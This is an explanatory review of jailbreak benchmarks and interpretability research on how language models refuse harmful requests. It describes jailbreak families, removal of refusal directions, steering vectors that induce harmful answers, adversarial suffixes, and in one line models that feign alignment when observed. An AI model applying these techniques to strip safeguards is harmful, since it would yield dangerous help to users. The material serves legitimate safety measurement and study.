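# What black-box attack statistics can reveal about a model's internal safety mechanisms

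## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. For example, they normally decline to help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt altered so that a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies, academics and government institutes measure how often different kinds of jailbreak work. Most researchers outside the company that built the model can only send prompts and read responses, so they count refusals and answers without seeing the computation that produced them. How much can those counts reveal about the way a model implements refusal?

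In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which reports figures from October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight models 264 harmful requests from eleven areas, such as violent crime and privacy. They sent each request plainly and then again inside known types of jailbreak. A judge, here a set of language models, decided which responses were unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Averaged over the eight models, it varied a good deal between attack families, which are groups of jailbreaks that use the same kind of alteration.

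| How the request reached the model | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Plainly, with no attack | 11.1% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas, which demand an answer in a set structure | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override of the model's instructions, and two kinds of perturbation of the text | 12.0% to 14.9% |

Encoding hides a request's harmful words but barely helps the attacker, while a fictional frame can leave them in full view and helps a lot. One possible explanation is that the models check for disguised text but not for harmful fiction. An encoded request can also fail because the model could not decode it and replied with something harmless, which Maple and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the low figures. In that case, the low success rate of encoding would not be evidence for or against any check.

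### How a model produces an answer, or a refusal

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next, and picks one token, usually with some randomness. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The model produces refusals the same way, giving a high probability to "I", then to "can't", and so on. Because of the randomness, it can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer the same prompt on another.

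A model turns text into scores through a series of layers, often several dozen. It first gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long. Each layer then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), attention heads in a layer move information between token positions, while a second component, the MLP, works on the vector at each position and adds more abstract content. A position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, but never on later ones. After the last layer, the model computes the scores for the next token from the vector at the final position.

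An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token position. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. Training sets the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units, and in ordinary use these stay the same from one conversation to the next. If a model in any sense represents a request as harmful, and this affects the reply, the activations must contain some trace of it.

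Models learn to refuse through training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but has little tendency to refuse requests. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. When the examples and rewards favour declining harmful requests, the weights shift until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of such a request.

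Nobody writes a rule for refusing at any point in this process. Developers choose the examples and the rewards, and the optimisation changes the weights in whatever way produces the rewarded behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, not what they learn. A developer who wants to know how its own model refuses therefore has to examine the model's internals, as an outsider with the weights would.

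### Who can see what

Black-box access means being able only to send prompts and read responses, as any paying customer can. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's guide to attacks on AI, calls a similar capability "query access."

Grey-box access adds some output or control, such as the probability the model gave each token or the ability to set the first words of the answer. Even a small addition can matter. Suppose a model answers a certain harmful request once in a hundred tries. A tester who sends it twenty times has about an 82% chance of seeing only refusals, and will then have trouble telling this model from one that answers once in a million tries. Token probabilities could show the difference in a single query, at least where a refusal depends on how the reply opens.

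Definitions of grey-box access differ. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes further training of the model and a limited view of its activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the logs, system prompts and tool-use records that a business has when it deploys somebody else's model. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about refusal, because it separates evidence about inputs and outputs from evidence about internals.

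White-box access means being able to read and change a model's weights and activations. A researcher with this access can alter an activation partway through the computation and see how this affects the reply. Anyone with enough hardware can do this to an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. For closed models, usually only the developer has this access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

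Attack statistics are therefore accumulating. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking models, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 54 models, the tracker gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. We can rank the two models by these rates, but it is much harder to determine whether the rates also provide evidence about how the models differ internally.

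### Five hypotheses about refusal

Suppose every harmful request, whatever its subject or wording, raises one internal quantity, and the model refuses when that quantity passes a threshold. This threshold would be a shared gate for all refusals. Jailbreaks would differ mainly in how far they lower the quantity, so a strong attack should succeed on nearly every request that a weak one succeeds on. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, have a candidate for such a gate, called the refusal direction. It is a direction in activation space, and removing it reduces refusal while adding it induces refusal.

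Safety training may instead have produced several gates. Each could cover a subject, such as weapons or self-harm, or a form of prompt, such as encoded text or invented characters. An attack might then get past one gate but not another. Its success would be uneven, and a ranking of attacks that held for fraud might not hold for weapons.

A model might also represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. On this view, a harm detector flags the request, and a separate step either turns that detection into a refusal or fails to. One jailbreak could keep the detector from registering the harm, while another with an identical success rate could leave detection intact but prevent it from triggering a refusal. The two failures look the same from the outside because the model answers in both cases.

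A fourth idea is that safety training may have changed little beyond the first few words of a reply. Models write one token at a time, each one depends on the text so far, and a reply that opens by agreeing rarely turns into a refusal later. If this idea is right, a jailbreak's success would depend on whether it gets the model to start by complying, and disguising the request would help only by making that start more likely.

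A refusal may also come from outside the model. Commercial products often combine a model with other parts, including filters that read prompts or answers and block the harmful ones. A tester who sees only the final response can easily mistake a filter's refusal for the model's. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, separates refusals by the developer's interface from refusals by the model. It also tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, so a gap between the two groups can come from the filters as well as from the models.

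These hypotheses can be true together. A model may have a filter in front of it and one harm detector inside it that feeds several gates, and the first words of its reply may also matter a lot. It could also use different arrangements for different subjects.

Each of these accounts is plausible and can explain the MLCommons figures, so the figures give no reason to prefer one. If there is one shared gate, a fictional frame would affect it more strongly than an encoding does. If there are several, training would have covered encoded text better than fiction. If detection and decision are separate, role-play may leave detection of the harm intact but weaken the decision to refuse. If the opening words of the reply determine whether the model refuses, a demand for a set structure leaves little room for the usual apology. An outside filter might be good at decoding text and bad at judging stories.

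### What a statistic could establish

People draw claims of very different strength from tables like this one, and they often switch from one claim to another without saying so.

The weakest claim is a prediction that attacks of this family will keep working against this model, including on requests that nobody has tried yet. It requires no opinion about the model's internals. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its flaws, can do a good part of its job with predictions alone, because it needs to know which weaknesses are likely to recur and which ones to report first.

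A stronger claim narrows the set of possible mechanisms. Suppose a tester with grey-box access leaves a prompt unchanged but sets the first words of the reply, and refusals turn into answers. This result rules out any mechanism that reads only the prompt and settles the whole reply in advance, but several other mechanisms remain possible. A tester with black-box access can run only a weaker version of this test, because they have to ask for those opening words inside the prompt. That changes the prompt, and a gate that reads prompts may have responded to the change.

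Auditors have the most to gain from narrowing. Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to verify what developers claim about safety, but a claim that a safeguard works always covers more requests than anyone can test. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that sampling cannot efficiently cover such a large space of inputs. An auditor who finds a weakness therefore has to judge how far it extends. If all topics share one gate, a jailbreak that works for fraud may also work for weapons. If there are several gates, the weakness may be limited to one, which the developer can repair separately. And if a filter outside the model produced most of the refusals, good results for the product are only weak evidence that the same model is safe when it runs elsewhere without the filter.

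The strongest claim identifies the mechanism, for example that this model refuses through one shared gate rather than in some other way. To support such a claim, the data must be visibly different from what the rival mechanisms would have produced. This property is called identifiability, and it is easy to find results that lack it. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than they gave to the plain requests. The models may have failed to follow the altered prompts, they may have detected the alteration and refused because of it, or the judge may have misread disguised answers. Maple and colleagues write that their results do not distinguish among these explanations, only one of which involves a safety mechanism.

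Interpretability researchers aim for identification. Barez and colleagues describe an interpretability gap between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and worry that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Researchers can test a proposed mechanism directly in an open-weight model by changing its activations, but outsiders can rarely do this with a closed model. If a researcher finds a shared gate in an open model and wants to know whether a closed one refuses in the same way, attack statistics may be the only evidence available.

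## What has been found inside models that refuse

Researchers have tested several of these hypotheses directly in open-weight models, most of them small. Their results are the best available check on inferences from attack statistics. Much of this work builds on a 2024 paper that seemed to have found the shared gate.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. Chat software wraps every instruction in a template, whose closing tokens mark the end of the user's turn, and the researchers recorded the activations at those closing tokens. By then the model has processed the whole instruction and is about to reply. For each layer and each closing token, they averaged the activations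 over each group of instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x$$

Here $x$ is the activation for a single instruction. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual instructions, so the vector $r$ mainly reflects how the groups differ. Researchers call this the difference-in-means method.

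The method gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token, and Arditi and colleagues kept one per model. They chose the candidate whose removal reduced refusal the most, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from producing the "I" of "I cannot".

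To remove the direction, they subtracted from each activation the part that lies along it. With $\hat r$ for the same direction scaled to length one, the new activation is

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

If activations had only two components and the refusal direction pointed along the first, removing that direction would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). Removing it at every layer and token position prevented the model from representing anything along it. Adding the direction was simpler and only required replacing $x$ with $x + r$ at one layer, which moves a harmless instruction's activation towards the average for harmful instructions.

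The main test used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories such as fraud and malware. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models gave unsafe answers. When the researchers instead added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions too. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

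A second test, on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, shows how much the effect of removal can vary. It also shows the influence of the system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Harmful answers, unaltered model | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
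| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Even with the direction removed, the two larger Llama-2 models gave very few harmful answers when given the Llama-2 system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Something other than that direction must have kept them from giving more. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the wording of the guidelines is only part of the reason, and that the two families also respond differently to system prompts in general.

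The models still worked after the removal. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a fourth test, TruthfulQA, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because it includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes that resemble what models refuse.

The same paper includes an early study of how a jailbreak changes a model's internal activations. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that an optimisation program finds and an attacker appends to a request. The researchers took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the final activation and the refusal direction, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are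 perpendicular. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with the random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

The drop in the refusal signal was traced to the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the words of the request, but their attention shifted to the adversarial suffix when it was present, so less information about the request reached the refusal direction. This is how a jailbreak would work if there were one shared gate, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

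### Several directions with similar effects

A search for one direction per model will return only one, even if others exist. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step towards two goals. Adding more of the vector should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

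They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, in the shape of a cone. A cone here consists of every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. All the vectors in the cone should control refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, although at every size more of the sampled vectors failed as the number of dimensions grew.

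A model with five perpendicular refusal directions does not necessarily have five separate refusal mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction also weakened a second, perpendicular direction in later layers, because each layer computes its update from what the earlier layers produced. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several such directions in each model. Removing any of them produced more harmful answers than removing random vectors, though the effect was weaker for each new direction.

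In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as the researchers removed more of these independent directions together, and it eventually exceeded the effect of removing the single difference-in-means direction. It did not grow this way when they removed several difference-in-means directions from different layers. This makes sense if the independent directions belong to partly separate mechanisms, while the difference-in-means directions are copies of one direction. However, the researchers trained all the independent directions on the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that work very differently.

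Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, asked whether a model refuses different things in different ways. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories of request in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories were harmful, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others covered requests that were too vague to answer or required abilities the model lacks. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions computed from repeated samples of a single category had similarities of 0.95 or more, so sampling error cannot explain the differences between categories.

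Adding any one of these 11 directions made Gemma refuse nearly all requests, whether harmful or benign. The researchers tested 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. Depending on the direction, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of that half and 93% to 100% of the benign half. The wording of the refusals also varied with the direction. With a direction learned from requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma explained that it was only an AI, whereas directions learned from harmful requests produced objections about law and morality. An attack success rate does not record this wording, although any tester can read it.

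To explain the common effect, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features. They found that many categories of refusal share a core of features, while many other features are specific to one or a few categories. Adding any of the 11 directions would then activate the shared core.

When Joad and colleagues removed a direction learned from one category, at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals turned into answers, compared with 81.1% when they removed one learned from a mixture of all 11 categories. Removing a general safety direction in the same test changed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. Yet they also report that removing a safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, while the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of vague or impossible requests. The two results for safety directions are hard to reconcile, and the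 experiments that added directions give stronger evidence for a shared core.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

A difference-in-means direction usually comes from comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. The two groups differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses, so the direction could represent either. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their "refusal direction" might represent something like harm or danger.

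A measurement by Joad and colleagues suggests that this worry is justified. They computed one direction by comparing harmful requests the model refused with harmless requests it answered, and another by comparing harmless requests it wrongly refused with harmless requests it answered. Both comparisons involve refusal, but only the first involves harm. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which is hard to explain if the first direction mainly represents refusal.

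To distinguish harmfulness from refusal inside a model, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, as well as harmful requests it refused and harmless ones it answered. They examined the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the template's closing tokens. They had noticed that a model may stop refusing a request when those closing tokens are missing.

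At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to refused harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by the model's behaviour, so those same requests lay closer to the harmless requests that it answered. The model seems to detect harm first and determine its response a few tokens later.

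Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the standard steering test could not distinguish them. They needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words.

They created one by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request was harmful and "No" if it wasn't. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the correct response to a harmful request is now an agreeable word. Zhao and colleagues describe the typical results as follows:

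| Request | Change to the activations | Answer to "could this cause harm?" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Harmful | Refusal direction added | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the verdict in both cases. The refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" regardless of the request, even when "No" meant calling a harmful request harmless. In that case, a vector that represented harm should have pushed it away from "No".

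The forced choice limits the effect the refusal direction could have, since "No" is the only negative answer available. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers said that without the forced choice, the model sometimes ignores the question and declines to help, and sometimes still answers with something like "No". The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about what exactly the refusal direction represents.

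Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals on jailbreak prompts. The refusal signal was low overall, as expected for prompts that get answers. The harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak, so the model represented these prompts as harmful but answered them anyway.

The result also helps reconcile two earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix suppressed their direction, and they contrasted this with Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that such suffixes hardly changed the model's representation of harmfulness. The findings can both hold if Arditi and colleagues, who read activations after the instruction, were measuring something closer to refusal than to harmfulness.

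The harmfulness signal is fairly durable. It barely changed when Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful requests. They also built a detector from the signal. On persuasion-based jailbreaks against Qwen2, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to flag unsafe text. Part of the signal may predate safety training. An exploratory study of Olmo, an open language model, found that harmfulness directions from late in pre-training already had a modest effect on the finished chat model, while those from post-training had a much stronger one.

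It is unclear how many jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal intact. *HARC* (2026), which presents a training method that ties the two directions together, describes jailbreaks as suppressing both signals before the model begins to reply. Zhao and colleagues' finding covers only some kinds of jailbreak, so each account could be right about different attacks.

### Attention heads, neurons and circuits

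Finding a direction in a model's activations does not identify the parts of the network that compute it. Researchers have looked for those parts by disabling attention heads, with widely varying results. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that disabling only the head that scored highest on a measure of importance to safety significantly weakened the defences of Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports almost no effect in three other models, where disabling up to 20 "safety heads" changed at most one refusal per model and disabling 20 random heads changed none.

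*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that disabling attention heads affected models differently. Llama-3 gave detailed harmful answers with 50 heads disabled. A Qwen model instead became evasive, often apologising and claiming not to understand the request. Such replies made up 4% of the total with 100 heads disabled, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. Disabling that many heads may have damaged the model's ability to understand the request rather than a safety check. In Llama-2, the most important heads were largely the same across 50 harmful prompts and lay mainly in the middle and upper layers, which suggests that the model handles different requests partly through the same components.

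The studies used different models and chose heads in different ways, which may account for much of the disagreement. Redundancy could also contribute. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. If attention heads back each other up in a similar way, a model could normally rely on a head and still refuse without it.

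Two studies, as Arditi and colleagues describe them, also provide some evidence about individual neurons. Wei and colleagues (2024) reportedly weakened safety while preserving the model's usefulness by removing a set of neurons and related weight components. Li and colleagues (2024) reportedly altered refusal by setting selected neurons in each layer to zero, with unclear effects on overall performance.

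In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for a complete circuit for compliance rather than refusal, meaning the connections through which Llama-2-7B-chat produces an agreeable reply to a request with an adversarial suffix. An automated search selected 5% of the model's roughly 1.6 million connections. The researchers then disabled this circuit while the model generated its first token and let the intact model write the rest.

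Without the circuit, the model refused 48% of jailbreak prompts about hacking and theft, and 80% of a broader harmful set. When Mehrbod and colleagues left the circuit intact and started the reply with a random token as a baseline, the model refused 28% and 30%, respectively. So the circuit matters, but disturbing the first token alone restored a good share of the refusals. This supports the hypothesis that a reply's opening words strongly influence whether the model refuses, at least in this model and for this kind of attack. The evidence for the circuit itself is weaker, because the model produced nonsense when it wrote whole replies without it, and the researchers did not check whether other tasks depend on the same connections. Different circuits may also reproduce the same behaviour equally well.

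### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these studies examined models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first write out their working in a chain of thought, which can run to many sentences. The decision to refuse could form before, during or after this reasoning.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether refusal is settled before a model starts reasoning. They gave four open-weight models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought, and for each chain, five final answers. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful reply. If refusal were settled before the reasoning, scores would vary as much within a single chain as across different chains. In all four models, they varied less within a chain. In OpenAI's open-weight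 model GPT-OSS-20B, scores hardly varied once the chain was fixed, with an average standard deviation of 0.003. When such a model refuses a prompt once and complies with it the next time, the difference probably comes from the reasoning.

The outcome forms earlier in the reasoning of some models than others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a small model trained to imitate the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers picked prompts for which its chain of thought clearly drove the outcome, and on many of them the first sentence determined it. For one request, 15 continuations of one opening sentence scored 0.98 on average, while 15 continuations of a near-paraphrase scored 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model that learned from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome formed gradually. The difference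 in training may explain the contrast, but the models also differ in size.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed refusal directions, using 24 requests that all four models normally refused. Average scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and on whether the direction came from the end of the prompt or from the chain of thought. The models typically lost 5% to 30% of their performance on harmless reasoning tests, so refusal was harder to separate from general ability than Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models.

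A model's written reasoning can make its refusal harder to reverse. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal. They reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought, 70% with no chain of thought, and 94% when the model wrote a new chain under steering. With steering switched off, the new chain alone kept 48% of that effect. For this model, a complete account of refusal has to include the text it has already produced as well as its activations.

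Other measurements do not split cleanly between chat and reasoning models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), removing one direction from the reasoning model Qwen3-14B gave an attack success rate of 91%. In *PRISM* (2026), the same kind of removal raised harmful compliance by 30.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 3.4 in Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen experiments used different requests and different methods for finding the direction, so they do not show that larger models resist removal.

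Harmfulness and refusal also seem to be separate in reasoning models. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between their harmfulness and compliance directions. When a model had to classify a harmful request, subtracting the compliance direction made it decline the task, whereas subtracting the harmfulness direction made it classify the request as safe.

### What an intervention can prove

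If refusals disappear when a researcher removes a direction, the model needed that direction to refuse under those conditions, but ordinary jailbreaks may not work by weakening it. To learn how a jailbreak works, researchers have to measure the unaltered model during the jailbreak, as Arditi and colleagues did for one suffix and Zhao and colleagues did for several kinds of attack. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially constructed prompts could suppress one of their independent directions. These prompts succeeded 36% of the time, but the result doesn't establish that common jailbreaks suppress the same direction.

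Almost any disturbance might also weaken refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Rogue Scalpel* by adding random vectors to the activations of several open-weight models. The models answered none of the 100 JailbreakBench requests without the added vectors, but the vectors raised the chance of a harmful answer to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. The average over 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge counted incoherent text as safe, so the harmful answers were usable. At the strength used for Llama, the vectors lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test by less than one point.

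Vectors with an unrelated meaning can have the same effect or a worse one. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder, many of them for harmless concepts such as brand identity, and got harmful answers 4.6% of the time. The features that produced harmful answers had almost no cosine similarity with a known refusal direction, so they were not simply cancelling it. Steering worked best in the early and middle layers, and the researchers suggest that it interferes with the computation that leads to a refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised attack success from 4% to 42%.

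These controls matter more for experiments that add a vector than for those that remove one. An added random vector can be as large as the experimenter likes, but removing a random direction changes an activation very little, because the activation typically has only a tiny component along that direction. In Qwen 2.5 14B, whose activations contain 5,120 numbers, that component is typically about 1.4% of the activation's length. The large effects of removing a refusal direction are therefore unlikely to come from general damage. Among experiments that add vectors, those of Joad and colleagues are better controlled than most, because they compared their refusal features with random sets of features and found that the random sets had much weaker effects.

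A strong steering effect does not show that a direction represents what researchers say it does. *PRISM* examines whether models pretend to share their developers' aims when they believe they are being observed. Adding a direction that supposedly represented this pretence changed how often Llama complied with harmful requests, but a control direction learned only from refusals changed compliance at least as much.

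In Llama-3.1-8B, random steering also had uneven effects across subjects, producing harmful answers in 13% of attempts in the category of fraud and deception but only 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm. Because random vectors contain no information about fraud, the difference must come from how the model handles the requests. A single gate shared by all subjects could produce it if fraud requests normally lie closer to the gate's threshold. A tester who saw the same rates from a jailbreak could easily misread them as evidence that the jailbreak exploits a weakness specific to fraud, or that the model has a separate gate for each subject.

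## What an attack success rate records

A tester sends an altered prompt and records whether the attack succeeded. An attack on a commercial product can fail at several points, and the model's refusal is only one of them.

A filter may block the prompt before it reaches the model. If the prompt gets through, the model has to identify the request, which can be hard when the attacker has encoded it, translated it or hidden it in a story. The model may then refuse. If it doesn't, it still has to be able to give a useful answer, and a second filter may block that answer before it reaches the tester. Finally, a judge reads whatever the tester received and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

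Leave the judge aside for the moment. An attempt really succeeds only if the prompt passes the input filter ($I$), the model understands it ($U$), the model does not refuse ($N$), the answer is useful ($A$) and the answer passes the output filter ($O$). The probability of success is therefore

$$s = P(I)\;P(U \mid I)\;P(N \mid I,U)\;P(A \mid I,U,N)\;P(O \mid I,U,N,A)$$

where the bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds even if the stages influence one another. Only the third factor describes refusal by the model, and it covers only the prompts that passed the filter and that the model understood.

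Suppose model A understands every altered prompt and fails to refuse 30% of them, while model B understands only 40% of the prompts and fails to refuse 75% of those. Both answer usefully in 80% of the cases where they understand the prompt and don't refuse. With no filters and a perfect judge, the attack success rate is 0.24 for both models (1 × 0.3 × 0.8 for A and 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.8 for B).

| Outcome per 100 prompts | Model A | Model B |
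|---|---|---|
| Model does not understand the request | 0 | 60 |
| Model understands and refuses | 70 | 10 |
| Model answers uselessly | 6 | 6 |
| Model answers usefully | 24 | 24 |

Model A refuses 70% of the harmful requests it understands, and model B refuses 25%. The attack succeeds 24% of the time against both, even though their refusal mechanisms differ in strength against it. The success rate against B is also a poor guide to the rate against later versions. If a later version of B understood every prompt and nothing else changed, the attack would succeed 60% of the time.

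Equal counts of unsafe replies may also conceal differences between languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used two judges to grade Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful requests in ten languages. One judge, GPT-4o, marked 33 replies unsafe in both Vietnamese and Javanese. But it marked 263 Vietnamese replies safe and 19 "invalid", compared with 163 safe and 139 invalid in Javanese. If "invalid" mostly means garbled or irrelevant, the model handled the two languages very differently.

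### How judges change the number

The recorded rate also depends on the judge's mistakes. Let $t$ be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR} = t\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

They then consider two systems that both have a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge can still score one system at 0.6 and the other at 0.46. This would happen if it correctly identified 90% of successes but counted 30% of failures as successes on the first system, with rates of 76% and 16% on the second. Real judges' error rates also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from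 Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this error with other models.

Failures miscounted as successes distort the recorded rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model's true success rate is 1%, and the judge labels every success correctly but counts 5% of failures as successes. The recorded rate is then about 6%, and roughly five out of six recorded successes are errors.

Measured judge accuracy in 2026 ranged from excellent to little better than guessing. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The best, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. On the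 second set, which contained no outright refusals, people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes that the JailbreakBench judge recorded.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against human labels for 6,642 replies and found that their accuracy was close to chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, had agreed with people 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set. In the 2026 study, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, its accuracy on replies to unaltered requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

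The choice of replies explains much of the gap. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy refusals, so the result does not mean that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. But a single flag can be weak evidence of harm, since the labellers found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful. The problem is worst for attacks that generate many candidate replies, because each reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt had the highest success rate before correction for these mistakes and the lowest afterwards.

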